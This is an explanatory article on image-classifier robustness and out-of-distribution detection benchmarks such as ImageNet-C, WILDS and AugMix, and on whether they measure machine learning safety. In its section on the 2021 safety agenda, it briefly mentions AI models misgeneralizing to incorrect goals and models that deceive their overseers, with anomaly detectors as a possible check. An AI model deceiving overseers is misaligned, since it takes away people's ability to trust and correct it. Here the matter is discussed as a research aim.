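# Robustness and out-of-distribution detection benchmarks as measures of machine learning safety

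## Distribution shift and why it was counted as a safety problem

Distribution shift is a difference between a machine learning model's training data and the data it receives in use. Models often do much worse under such a shift than their test scores suggest, and between 2018 and 2022 researchers built a series of public test sets, or benchmarks, to measure the drop. Some of these benchmarks measure robustness, which is how well a model keeps its performance when the data change. Others measure out-of-distribution detection, also called anomaly detection, which is whether a system can flag an input from outside its training distribution instead of classifying it. Several of these researchers, especially Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at UC Berkeley, presented the work as research on the safety of machine learning. People still disagree about whether it was safety research, and much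 of the disagreement is about what exactly the benchmarks test.

### Classifiers, test sets and confidence

Most of the benchmarks test image classifiers, which are programs that take a photograph and return one label from a fixed list. Engineers train a classifier on photographs that people have labelled, adjusting its internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. They then measure its accuracy on a test set of labelled photographs held back from training. The training and test photographs usually come from one collection, split at random, so they share the same cameras, websites and mix of subjects. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed. Test accuracy is a fair estimate of accuracy on new photographs as long as that assumption holds, but guarantees very little otherwise.

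ImageNet, the dataset behind most of this work, is a collection of web photographs that people sorted into 1,000 classes, such as goldfish and school bus. AlexNet, a neural network, won the ImageNet competition in 2012 and started the shift to deep learning. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from 2015, became the standard model for trying out new methods and test sets. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) reports error rates on ordinary ImageNet photographs of 43.5% for AlexNet and 23.9% for ResNet-50.

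A classifier also produces a confidence. For each photograph the network computes one raw score per class, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and a formula called the softmax turns these into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a toy classifier with three classes, dog, cat and fox, produces raw scores of 4, 2 and 1. The softmax function converts these to probabilities of about 84% dog, 11% cat and 4% fox. The largest, 84%, is the maximum softmax probability, which researchers usually call the classifier's confidence. Because softmax uses exponentials, moderate gaps between scores become large gaps in confidence. Raising the dog score from 4 to 7, for example, raises the confidence to 99%. The three probabilities must add up to 100%, so the classifier can't assign any probability to "none of these".

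### Fog, a new mix and a teapot

Suppose someone trains the toy classifier on clear photographs and then shows it a dog in fog. The pixels look unlike anything in training, but "dog" is on the list and is still the right answer. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness for this kind of case. Ordinary accuracy is the probability that the classifier $f$ gives the right label $y$ for an image $x$. Their corruption robustness takes the same probability after a corruption $c$, such as fog or blur, and averages it over a set $C$ of corruptions, weighted by roughly how often each occurs:

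$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}(f(c(x)) = y)\right]$$

Corruption robustness is a model's average performance under common image corruptions. Adversarial robustness, the better-known topic at the time, instead concerns the worst small change an attacker could make to an image.

Data can also shift without any single input looking odd. In *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) report that a model labeling land use in satellite images was right on 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of images from Africa. If 90% of the test images came from the Americas and the rest from Africa, such a model would score about 53%. If half the images in use were African, it would score about 44%, even though only the proportions had changed. Koh and colleagues call this subpopulation shift, where the training and test data contain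 the same groups in different proportions. Because a good average can hide poor performance on one group, they usually score a model by its worst group. When the test data come from groups missing from training, such as a hospital that supplied no training patients, they call the problem domain generalization.

If the toy classifier receives a picture of a teapot, its softmax will still divide 100% of the probability among dog, cat and fox, so its prediction will be wrong.

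Robustness matters for the foggy dog and the satellite images because a correct answer exists and a better model could find it. The teapot has no correct answer for the model to give, so the useful output is a flag. A detector gives each input an anomaly score, higher for inputs it treats as unfamiliar, and flags those above some threshold. The simplest score, the negative of the maximum softmax probability, comes from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). In that paper, Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel showed that correctly classified examples tend to get higher confidence than mistakes or out-of-distribution inputs. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection".

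The line between these cases is less sharp than the examples suggest. If the fog is thick enough, nobody could identify the dog, and flagging the image would again be better than guessing a label. Hendrycks and Gimpel counted realistically distorted inputs among the examples a detector should catch. A foggy photograph can therefore test either robustness or detection, depending on what the tester decides the system should do with it.

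### The accident argument of 2016

A classifier that does badly in fog could simply be a mediocre classifier. The best-known argument that such failures are also a safety problem appears in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), written by six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Public discussion of AI risk had mostly concerned superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. The paper argued that these extreme scenarios invited speculation and were unnecessary. It focused instead on accidents, in which someone builds and deploys a system for a particular task and gets harmful and unexpected results.

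"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorted accidents by where the process went wrong. The designer may write down the wrong objective, and the system may then damage things the objective leaves out or exploit a loophole in it. The designer may know the right objective but find it impractical to check often whether the system meets it. Or the objective may be right, and the system would behave correctly if its beliefs were perfect, but it learned from too little data, from poorly chosen data or with too weak a model. Robustness to distributional shift belongs to this last group, along with safe exploration, the problem of trying new actions without disaster. In this scheme, distribution shift is a problem of mistaken beliefs in a system that has the right objective.

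"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses a cleaning robot as its running example. Harsh chemicals that worked well on factory floors could do a lot of damage in an office, and a robot that has never encountered pets may try to wash the office's pets with soap. In the paper's account, such errors are a safety problem and not just poor performance because they are silent. Speech recognition systems trained on clean recordings do very badly on noisy ones while often remaining highly confident, which some of the paper's authors had seen in their own work. A wrong diagnosis made with high confidence never reaches a human for review. An automated controller might overload a power grid because it wrongly but confidently detects a shortage in one region. Safety checks can also fail without anyone noticing, for example when a vehicle relies on a learned vision system to decide whether the route is clear.

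The argument for treating distribution shift as a safety problem seems right, but it applies only when a model makes an error, nothing warns of the error, and something acts on the output. A photograph benchmark can show only the first two. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged much of this when they wrote that systems that only make recommendations to people typically have limited potential to cause harm. They expected the danger to grow as systems gained direct control over the world.

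"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" considers a model that is trained on a distribution $p_0$ and runs on a possibly different distribution $p^*$, from which the engineers have few or no labelled examples. The model should often perform well on $p^*$, and it should detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. These two requirements roughly correspond to robustness and out-of-distribution detection.

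Amodei and colleagues also explained why standard statistical methods do not solve the problem. One classical method assumes covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change but the relation between an input and its right answer stays the same. Engineers can then weight each training example by $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$, the ratio of how common that kind of input is in use to how common it is in training. If foggy photographs make up 1% of the training set and 50% of the photographs in use, each foggy one counts 50 times, and the estimate depends heavily on a small number of images. If the training set has no foggy photographs, reweighting cannot help. They also objected that nobody can test the covariate shift assumption, which they considered especially bad for safety because a method that relies on it can fail silently.

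"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also called for research on how a system should act once it detects a situation it may not handle well, which it described as mostly unexplored. In an emergency, there may be no time to ask a person. An agent might instead move closer to a speaker it cannot hear, or fall back on a cautious routine. The image benchmarks did little to advance this research, because a classifier that labels a fixed set of photographs has no next action to choose.

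*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) still treats the list as a commonly cited taxonomy, and compares three of the problems with real cases to look for what their definitions miss.

### Robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety

Five years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) revised this agenda. Two of its four authors, Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman, had also worked on the 2016 list. The paper defined ML safety broadly, as research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term risks and rare, extreme ones. Its stated focus was cases where greater capabilities can be expected to reduce safety, or where the problem looks likely to get harder for some other reason. A weakness that goes away as models improve would fit this focus poorly.

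"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" divided the field into four areas. Robustness means withstanding hazards, monitoring means identifying them, alignment means building models that represent and safely pursue human values, and systemic safety means reducing dangers in the surroundings, such as cyberattacks or bad decisions by institutions. A footnote illustrates this with a wet floor, a hazard whose risk depends on how common it is, how exposed people are to it and how badly it hurts them. A fall tends to hurt young adults less than the elderly, which corresponds to robustness. A warning sign that people heed lowers exposure, which corresponds to monitoring. A fan that dries the floor faster corresponds to systemic safety. The footnote gives no wet-floor example for alignment, which it describes as making the system itself less hazardous.

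The benchmarks fall into the first two areas, robustness and monitoring. Hendrycks and colleagues cite WILDS and ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich's test set of corrupted images, as existing robustness benchmarks. Out-of-distribution detection comes under monitoring, where it is meant to warn operators and flag new kinds of misuse. On a three-point scale of importance, Hendrycks and colleagues give anomaly detection three points and robustness to rare events two.

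The test sets differ considerably from the situations used to motivate them. The robustness chapter opens with the 2010 Flash Crash, when automated trading systems overreacted to one another and a trillion dollars of stock value vanished within minutes. It then describes stop signs that a driverless car should ignore, such as one a traffic officer is holding upside down. The test sets contain images such as blurred photographs of dogs. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to have been aware of this gap, since they asked for new benchmarks with more extreme shifts, and for work beyond classification on agents that competently carry out the wrong routine, such as a digital assistant that books a flight to the wrong city.

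They also tied distribution shift to alignment more closely than the 2016 list had. They wrote that even if someone built a system with aligned objectives, rare events could cause it to misgeneralize and pursue incorrect goals. Distribution shift could therefore change the goal, which the earlier scheme had taken as given. They also suggested that anomaly detectors might help catch models that deceive their overseers. Nobody had made such large claims for benchmarks of foggy photographs. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes the resulting notion of safety as broader than the 2016 one, and its breadth later became a subject of dispute.

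### What the benchmark papers claimed for themselves

The 2021 scheme sorted benchmarks that already existed, so it is worth looking at what their builders wrote when they released them.

Hendrycks and Dietterich came closest to a safety claim. "Safety-critical" appears in their abstract, introduction and conclusion, and they thank the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, for a grant. But "safety-critical" is an old engineering term for any system whose failure can hurt people, and their reference list does not include *Concrete Problems*. They also gave a quite different reason to use the benchmark, which concerned building better vision systems. They said it might measure progress in representation learning better than ordinary ImageNet accuracy does.

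In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues introduced ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that classifiers mislabel. They called robustness an important aim as vision systems enter "increasingly precarious environments". They wrote for researchers in computer vision and adversarial examples, and thanked the US National Science Foundation for funding. They did not mention AI safety in 2019 or in the 2021 revision, which added ImageNet-O, a companion set for out-of-distribution detection.

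WILDS has a much larger team, mostly from Stanford, and a plainer purpose. Koh and colleagues wrote in their introduction that they hoped for models that "can therefore be deployed reliably in the wild", but they did not connect this aim to AI safety there. The acknowledgements contain a hint of a connection. They list awards from the National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker with a programme on risks from advanced AI.

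Funders were more explicit about safety than the papers were. According to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*, the foundation recommended $1,337,600 in May 2017 for Liang, the last-listed author of WILDS, and three graduate students to work on AI safety and alignment. The WILDS acknowledgements do not specify which award paid for the benchmark, so the link is only suggestive. The Future of Life Institute's *Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness* describes another grant to Liang. Its project summary begins with the conditions for deploying AI safely and gives the example of a driving system that does well on validation tests without understanding the human values behind the outputs its designers want. These grants show that people who funded AI safety research considered robustness part of it, but not that any benchmark measures safety. Open Philanthropy's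 stated goals for its grants to leading AI researchers also included training younger researchers and further establishing AI safety as a research field.

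## How ImageNet-C measures robustness to image corruption

ImageNet-C is a test set of photographs artificially damaged by noise, blur, fog or heavy compression. It measures how often an ImageNet classifier mislabels them, and for years it was the standard robustness test in image classification. Hendrycks and Dietterich presented it as a way to show which classifiers are preferable in safety-critical applications. How well it does this depends on which kinds of damage it includes and how it adds up the errors.

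### Seventy-five versions of each photograph

ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 labelled photographs that classifiers do not train on. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote programs that apply 15 types of corruption, grouped into four families, to these photographs. They added four extra types for researchers to use while developing a method.

| Family | Test corruptions | Spare type |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | speckle noise |
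| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | spatter |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | saturation |

Most of the programs imitate something that happens to real photographs. Gaussian noise looks like the grain in a picture taken in low light. Impulse noise scatters wrongly coloured pixels over the image, as bit errors can. Zoom blur imitates a camera moving quickly towards an object. Each type comes in five severities, from barely visible to nearly unrecognizable, which makes 75 corrupted versions of each photograph and 3.75 million images in total. Where possible, the programs also vary the effect from image to image, for example by generating a different fog pattern for each photograph.

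A photograph of a dog keeps its label when a program adds fog, so nobody has to label the corrupted images again. The same photographs also exist in clean form, so any rise in error comes from the corruption. With a collection of real foggy photographs, a rise in error could also come from a different mix of subjects.

The benchmark is meant to measure how well a classifier handles corruptions it has not seen before. Hendrycks and Dietterich compared this to people, who have no trouble with an unfamiliar Instagram filter. An early version of their paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), therefore ruled out training on any of the 75 corruptions. In the 2019 version, they only discourage such training and ask researchers to state clearly whether they did it, and they allow training on other distortions, such as uniform noise. This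 permits training on distortions that resemble the test corruptions without copying them, which later became a problem.

### Average case and worst case

ImageNet-C estimates corruption robustness, which is an average over many corruptions. Researchers who study adversarial examples usually care about the worst case instead, which Hendrycks and Dietterich write as

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(x+\delta) = y)$$

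where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of ordinary labelled images, $\delta$ is a change to the pixel values, $\|\delta\|_p$ is its size and $b$ is a small limit on that size. The minimum stands for an attacker who looks for the change that does the most damage to this particular classifier. The ImageNet-C programs have no access to the classifier, so they cannot look for its weak points. They can, however, change the image far more than an attacker with a small budget could.

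As with the satellite images, a good average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a classifier labels 15% of images correctly under frost and 90% under each of the other 14 corruptions. Its average accuracy is still 85%, but that average would be a poor guide to how well it works in a vehicle in a cold region.

The formal definition partly allows for this by giving more weight to common corruptions, but the benchmark counts all 15 types equally, regardless of where a system will run.

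### Corruption error and relative corruption error

Scoring begins with two kinds of error rate. $E^f_{\text{clean}}$ is the share of clean photographs that classifier $f$ gets wrong, and $E^f_{s,c}$ is the share it gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Some corruptions are harder than others (fog tends to hide an object more than a change in brightness does), so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's errors on the same images. The result is the corruption error:

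$$\text{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower scores are better.

A classifier can get a low mCE simply because it makes few errors on any photograph, clean or corrupted. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also measured how much the error rises when the corruption appears:

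$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^f_{s,c} - E^f_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

Averaging this over the 15 types gives the relative mCE.

A model can do better than AlexNet on corruption error but worse on relative corruption error. Suppose AlexNet averages 80% error over the five severities of a hypothetical corruption and ResNet-50 averages 64%. Their actual error rates on clean images are 43.5% and 23.9%. ResNet-50's corruption error is 64/80, or 80%, meaning it makes a fifth fewer mistakes than AlexNet. But its error rises by 40.1 percentage points from its clean rate, compared with 36.5 for AlexNet, so its relative corruption error is about 110%.

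### What the 2019 tests found

Something close to this happened in the real results. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested networks that had trained only on clean ImageNet photographs:

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
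| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mCE fell by almost a quarter while relative mCE rose slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed and that higher accuracy explained most of the improvement. Relative mCE also averages over large differences between corruptions. ResNet-50's relative corruption error was 62 for brightness and 79 for fog, but 132 for JPEG compression and 146 for elastic distortion.

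The conclusion that years of progress had left robustness unchanged depends on measuring the decline in percentage points, which puts accurate models at a disadvantage because they have more accuracy to lose. If a corruption wiped out the image completely, AlexNet could lose only about 56 points and ResNet-50 about 76, so ResNet-50 would get a relative corruption error of about 135% even though both models had failed completely. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) instead measures the share of clean accuracy that a model keeps on corrupted images. The error rates that Hendrycks and Dietterich published work out to an average of about 79% on corrupted images for AlexNet and 61% for ResNet-50, so AlexNet kept about 37% of its clean accuracy and ResNet-50 about 51%. By that measure, robustness had improved quite a lot. Neither measure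 is obviously the right one, so the conclusion is weaker than it first looks.

Some newer designs did better even by relative mCE. DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean photographs but has a lower mCE and relative mCE. DenseNets and ResNeXts combine features from more layers or parallel paths than ResNets do, and larger versions improved further. Because of results like these, Hendrycks and Dietterich thought corruption robustness might track progress in vision better than clean accuracy does. Multiscale networks, which process fine detail and the overall picture side by side, reached an mCE of about 73 with clean accuracy slightly below ResNet-50's.

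Adjusting the images also helped a little. Hendrycks and Dietterich fine-tuned ResNet-50 on images processed with a form of histogram equalization, which evens out contrast in each region of a picture, and its mCE fell from 76.7 to 74.5. However, removing noise from the images before classification raised mCE to 82.1. They thought this was probably because the denoising program also smoothed away fine detail in images that had no noise, and the resulting losses outweighed the gains on noisy images. Smaller networks did not help either. A compact CondenseNet with 26.3% clean error had an mCE of 80.8.

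### ImageNet-P and unstable answers

Hendrycks and Dietterich released a second test set, ImageNet-P, for changes so small that they should hardly matter. Each photograph becomes a sequence of more than 30 frames. In one sequence the picture slides sideways one pixel at a time, and in others it slowly tilts, brightens or changes size. There are ten such perturbations. The main measurement is the flip probability, which is how often the classifier's answer changes from one frame to the next:

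$$\text{FP}^f_p = \frac{\text{number of answer changes between adjacent frames}}{m(n-1)}$$

Here $m$ is the number of sequences for perturbation $p$ and $n$ is the number of frames in each, so the denominator counts the adjacent pairs. Noise is random in each frame and does not build up, so each noisy frame is compared with the clean first frame rather than the previous frame. The mean flip rate is the model's flip probability divided by AlexNet's, averaged over the ten perturbations.

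On sequences in which the image changes size, ResNet-18's prediction changed between adjacent frames 15.6% of the time, or between four and five times over 30 steps showing the same object. Hendrycks and Dietterich argued that such erratic predictions undermine users' trust. But flip probability is useful only alongside accuracy, because its formula doesn't include the correct label. A classifier that labeled every photograph "goldfish" would have a flip probability of zero.

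Stability and corruption robustness were also partly separate. VGG-19 had a worse mCE than ResNet-18 but a better mean flip rate, 66.9 against 72.8. Adversarial logit pairing was designed to resist attackers, and other researchers had already broken it, but it still cut the flip probability under ordinary image changes by 41% in a test on smaller images.

Larger models still have this problem. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six large vision models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of common edits, including JPEG compression and changes in brightness. These models turn an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that other programs use for tasks such as classification. The edits shifted the embeddings enough that the paper calls the models generally non-robust. The edits also lowered accuracy on the tasks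 that used the embeddings.

### AlexNet, equal weights and five severities

The choice of baseline affects how much each corruption counts, although the formula works with any baseline and Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that "any baseline will do" in place of AlexNet. AlexNet averages 56.5% error on brightness and 92.3% on impulse noise. If a new method removes ten percentage points of error, its corruption error therefore falls by 17.7 points on brightness but only 10.8 on impulse noise. Progress counts most on the corruptions that AlexNet already handled best, which seems odd for a safety measure.

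*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) describes the AlexNet-based mCE as the established metric. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) instead uses a baseline of 100% error and averages over 19 corruptions, including the four extra ones. This makes its mCE a plain average error rate, which is easier to interpret, but mCE now refers to two different metrics. With a 100% baseline and the original 15 corruption types, ResNet-50 would score about 61 instead of 76.7.

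Giving all 15 types equal weight is also a problem because some of them test nearly the same thing. Laugros and colleagues trained one network on images with one corruption and a second network on images with another, then measured how well each network's training protected it against the other's corruption. They scored each pair's overlap from 0, if none of the protection carried over, to 1, if all of it did. The three noises, the four blurs and pixelation overlapped the most. These are eight of the 15 types, so a method that deals with damaged texture can improve more than half of the score at once.

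Published methods showed this pattern. DeepAugment, a training method that distorts images by passing them through altered neural networks, lowered ResNet-50's average corruption error by 22 points on those eight types and by 10 points on the other seven. Laugros and colleagues also found two simple corruptions that ImageNet-C did not cover: a band of one colour around the edge of the picture, and a plain square placed over part of it. DeepAugment made ResNet-50 worse on both. A good mCE is therefore weak evidence of robustness to corruptions outside the 15 types, even ordinary ones such as something stuck to a camera lens.

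The severity levels also leave gaps. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much visual information each corrupted image had lost, on a scale from none to all of it. For the nine ImageNet-C corruptions it checked, the five severities covered between 33% and 59% of that scale. Gaussian noise had almost no images in the milder half of the scale. Such gaps can change which model looks better. Two ResNet-50 models trained with stylized images swapped ranks when the paper tested them over a fuller range of noise.

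Some images at severity 5, the highest level, may be too damaged to be useful. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust a vision model's internal representations, leaves out this level because the corruption often hides the object. The standard ImageNet-C score counts these images as much as the rest, so a model loses points for mislabeling them, even though it might be safer for a deployed system to ask a human for help.

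The programs also may not closely resemble real damage. Real fog thickens with distance, while ImageNet-C's fog is a random cloudy pattern laid over a flat photograph. Later researchers added test sets to fill some of these gaps. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), for example, reports mCE on ImageNet-C together with 10 corruptions from ImageNet-C̄ and 12 from ImageNet-3DCC, which uses 3D information to imitate real-world distortions.

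### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Current models score much better on ImageNet-C than models did in 2019. *DINOv3* (2025) reported a score of 19.6 for Meta's seven-billion-parameter vision model of the same name, the lowest and therefore best result in a comparison with other leading models. Meta's Perception Encoder scored 22.7 and Google's SigLIP 2 scored 30.0. *DINOv2* (2023) had reported 45.3 for OpenCLIP, a large model trained on captioned web images.

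These numbers are not directly comparable with ResNet-50's 76.7. The newer models learned from far more data, and the researchers froze them and trained only a simple classifier on top. *DINOv3* also tested at a higher image resolution than *DINOv2*. Still, the gap is too large for these differences to explain. Assuming the usual division by AlexNet's errors, a score of 19.6 means an average error of roughly 15% on corrupted images. That is about four points above DINOv3's clean error of 11.6%, whereas ResNet-50's error rose by about 37 points. The decline that relative mCE measures is now much smaller, whether it is expressed in percentage points or as a share of accuracy.

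Clean accuracy alone does not explain the best scores either. SigLIP 2 classified 89.1% of clean photographs correctly and DINOv3 classified 88.4%, but SigLIP 2's corruption score was about 50% higher.

It is less clear that these models handle unfamiliar images well. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that large web collections already contain blurry, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. They searched LAION, a public collection of web images, and easily found pictures resembling ImageNet-C's corruptions, so most of the benchmark is no longer out-of-distribution for a model trained on such data. A network trained only on clean ImageNet photographs had to generalize to do well on ImageNet-C, but a web-trained model may have seen similar corruptions in training.

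Li and colleagues built a replacement for ImageNet-C from six distortions too strange to be common online, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with unrelated image patches. They also reduced the task to 16 broad classes. One large web-trained model correctly classified 99.8% of clean photographs but only 24.6% of those covered in patches. After training on the new distortions, it correctly classified 67.4% of the patch-covered photographs, so the pictures still contained enough information to classify many of them.

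Li and colleagues then tested 19 people in a laboratory. The best models matched the best human observers on three of the six distortions, including the mosaics, and clearly beat them on the other three. This suggests that progress on ImageNet-C did not come only from familiarity with blur and noise. But Shen and colleagues, who collected answers from 7,718 people online, had found that none of their 21 models matched average human accuracy over the full range of damage, with the largest gap on blur. The two groups used different models and distortions, and Shen and colleagues showed each picture for only 0.2 seconds, while Li and colleagues allowed 2.5. Hendrycks and Dietterich had called the "superhuman" classifiers of 2019 "decidedly subhuman" without testing people on ImageNet-C. Whether a current model is better or worse than people seems to depend on the kind of damage.

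## Whether training methods overfit ImageNet-C's corruption types

ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions are public and fixed, so a training method can overfit to them even if no one trains on the test images. This usually happens through augmentation, which randomly alters training images to give a network more variety. An augmentation that copies none of the test corruptions can still produce very similar images.

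Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, give a simple example. They trained several networks, each with a different augmentation, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes. They then tested the networks on motion blur, which was not among the augmentations. Geometric augmentations, such as shifting the picture sideways, helped a lot, but colour augmentations did not help at all. The training procedure overlaid several altered copies of each picture, and a stack of slightly shifted copies looks like motion blur.

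If most methods improved their mCE this way, the scores would be weak evidence of robustness to corruptions outside the list, unless training on one type of corruption also helps substantially with others.

### Early tests of transfer between distortions

In the first results, training on one type of noise gave networks little or no help with another. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained a version of ResNet-50 on images with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. When tested on uniform noise, which changes each pixel by a random amount, the network did about as well as random guessing among the 16 classes, although the two noises look much alike to a person. Training on more kinds of image hardly helped. A network trained on eight kinds, excluding one of these two noises, got 11% to 14% right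 on the excluded noise. Guessing would have scored about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

Results for blur were more mixed. In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* (Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich, 2016), an ordinary VGG-16 network had the right label among its five best guesses for 61.0% of images under strong defocus blur and 83.3% under horizontal motion blur. After some further training on sharp images and images with simulated camera shake, these figures rose to 82.4% and 88.5%. Training on defocus blur, however, slightly reduced accuracy on motion blur. The difference may arise because simulated camera shake follows arbitrary paths and so covers many kinds of smear, while defocus spreads light evenly in all directions.

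The results of this work suggest that training on a distortion also helps with similar distortions, although later papers often cite the work only for its failures.

### AugMix

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, concluded from the early failures that networks memorize fixed distortions, so training images should vary much more. Their method, also called AugMix, makes a new version of each photograph as follows:

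1. Pick one to three simple operations at random, such as rotating the picture or reducing its number of colour levels (posterizing), and apply them one after another.
2. Repeat this until there are three altered copies, each made from the original photograph.
3. Blend the three copies using random weights.
4. Blend the result with the original, again using a random weight.

In symbols, with random weights $m$ and $w_i$,

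$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x_{\text{orig}} + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x_{\text{orig}})$$

A long chain of operations can wreck a photograph. Blending several short chains with the original adds variety while keeping the object recognizable.

AugMix also changes what the network learns to minimize. For each photograph, the network predicts class probabilities for the original and for two AugMix versions, and training minimizes

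$$\mathcal{L}(p_{\text{orig}}, y) + \lambda\,\text{JS}(p_{\text{orig}}; p_{\text{augmix1}}; p_{\text{augmix2}})$$

The first term is the ordinary penalty for a wrong label. The second, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is zero when the three predictions agree and grows as they differ more. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of this second term.

AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6 to 68.4, and its error on clean photographs from 23.9% to 22.4%. Hendrycks and Dietterich had reported a better baseline mCE of 76.7, but later tests starting from that figure measured AugMix at 65.3, a similar gain. Much of the improvement came from variety. On CIFAR-10-C, the small-image version of ImageNet-C, random chains of operations reduced one network's error from 26.9% to 17.0%, and adding the blending and the agreement term reduced it to 11.2%.

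Hendrycks and colleagues took AugMix's operations from AutoAugment, an earlier method. They removed those that changed contrast, colour, brightness or sharpness, and one that blanked out part of the picture. They also used no noise or blur, and described the remaining operations as disjoint from the test corruptions. The operations do have different names from the corruptions, but the images they produce are less clearly distinct. AugMix can blend shifted copies of a photograph, much as in the CIFAR-10 example. The largest drops in corruption error were on contrast, from 79 to 58, and motion blur, from 84 to 66. But corruption error fell on all 15 types, so resemblance to one or two of them cannot explain the whole gain.

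### Training on noise

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, tried something much simpler. They took a trained ResNet-50 and trained it further, adding Gaussian noise to half of the images. Because Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions, they put the resulting scores in brackets and also reported accuracy without the three noise types:

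| Training | Accuracy on all 15 types | Accuracy on the 12 types other than noise |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| Adversarial noise | 50.4% | 47.0% |
| AugMix | 48.3% | 50.4% |

In adversarial noise training, a second network learns to produce the noise that most confuses the classifier, while the classifier learns to withstand it.

Rusak and colleagues argued that their gains did not come from overfitting to the noise types. The table supports this only in part. Training with Gaussian noise raised accuracy by 10.2 points overall but by 4.8 points on the 12 non-noise types, so accuracy on the three noise types must have risen from about 27% to about 59%. AugMix scored lower overall but gained 8.1 points on the non-noise types.

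The 4.8 points are still a real improvement on blur, weather and digital damage, which was unexpected given Geirhos and colleagues' results. Rusak and colleagues pointed out that the earlier experiments used much stronger noise. They found that the amount of noise mattered a great deal, but they chose it from nine levels, inspired by the benchmark's own, by comparing networks on ImageNet-C itself. This is another way to overfit a public test, since the best setting for these 15 corruptions may not be the best for others.

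They also doubted that anyone could draw a clean line between training and test distortions. AugMix's posterizing, for example, looks similar to JPEG compression.

### Recomputing normalization on the test images

A third approach keeps training the same and adjusts the network when it is given corrupted images. Many image classifiers use batch normalization, which rescales each of the network's internal features by subtracting a mean and dividing by a measure of spread. The network normally keeps using the values calculated from training images. Fog or noise shifts the features, so normalizing with these values gives every later layer inputs on the wrong scale.

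Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, recalculated these statistics from the corrupted test images, which requires no labels. With few images available, they combined the training mean $\mu_s$ with the test mean $\mu_t$:

$$\bar{\mu} = \frac{N}{N+n}\mu_s + \frac{n}{N+n}\mu_t$$

Here $n$ is the number of test images and $N$ sets how much the training mean counts. If $N$ is 16 and there is only one test image, that image gets a weight of 1/17. The same weighting applies to the variances.

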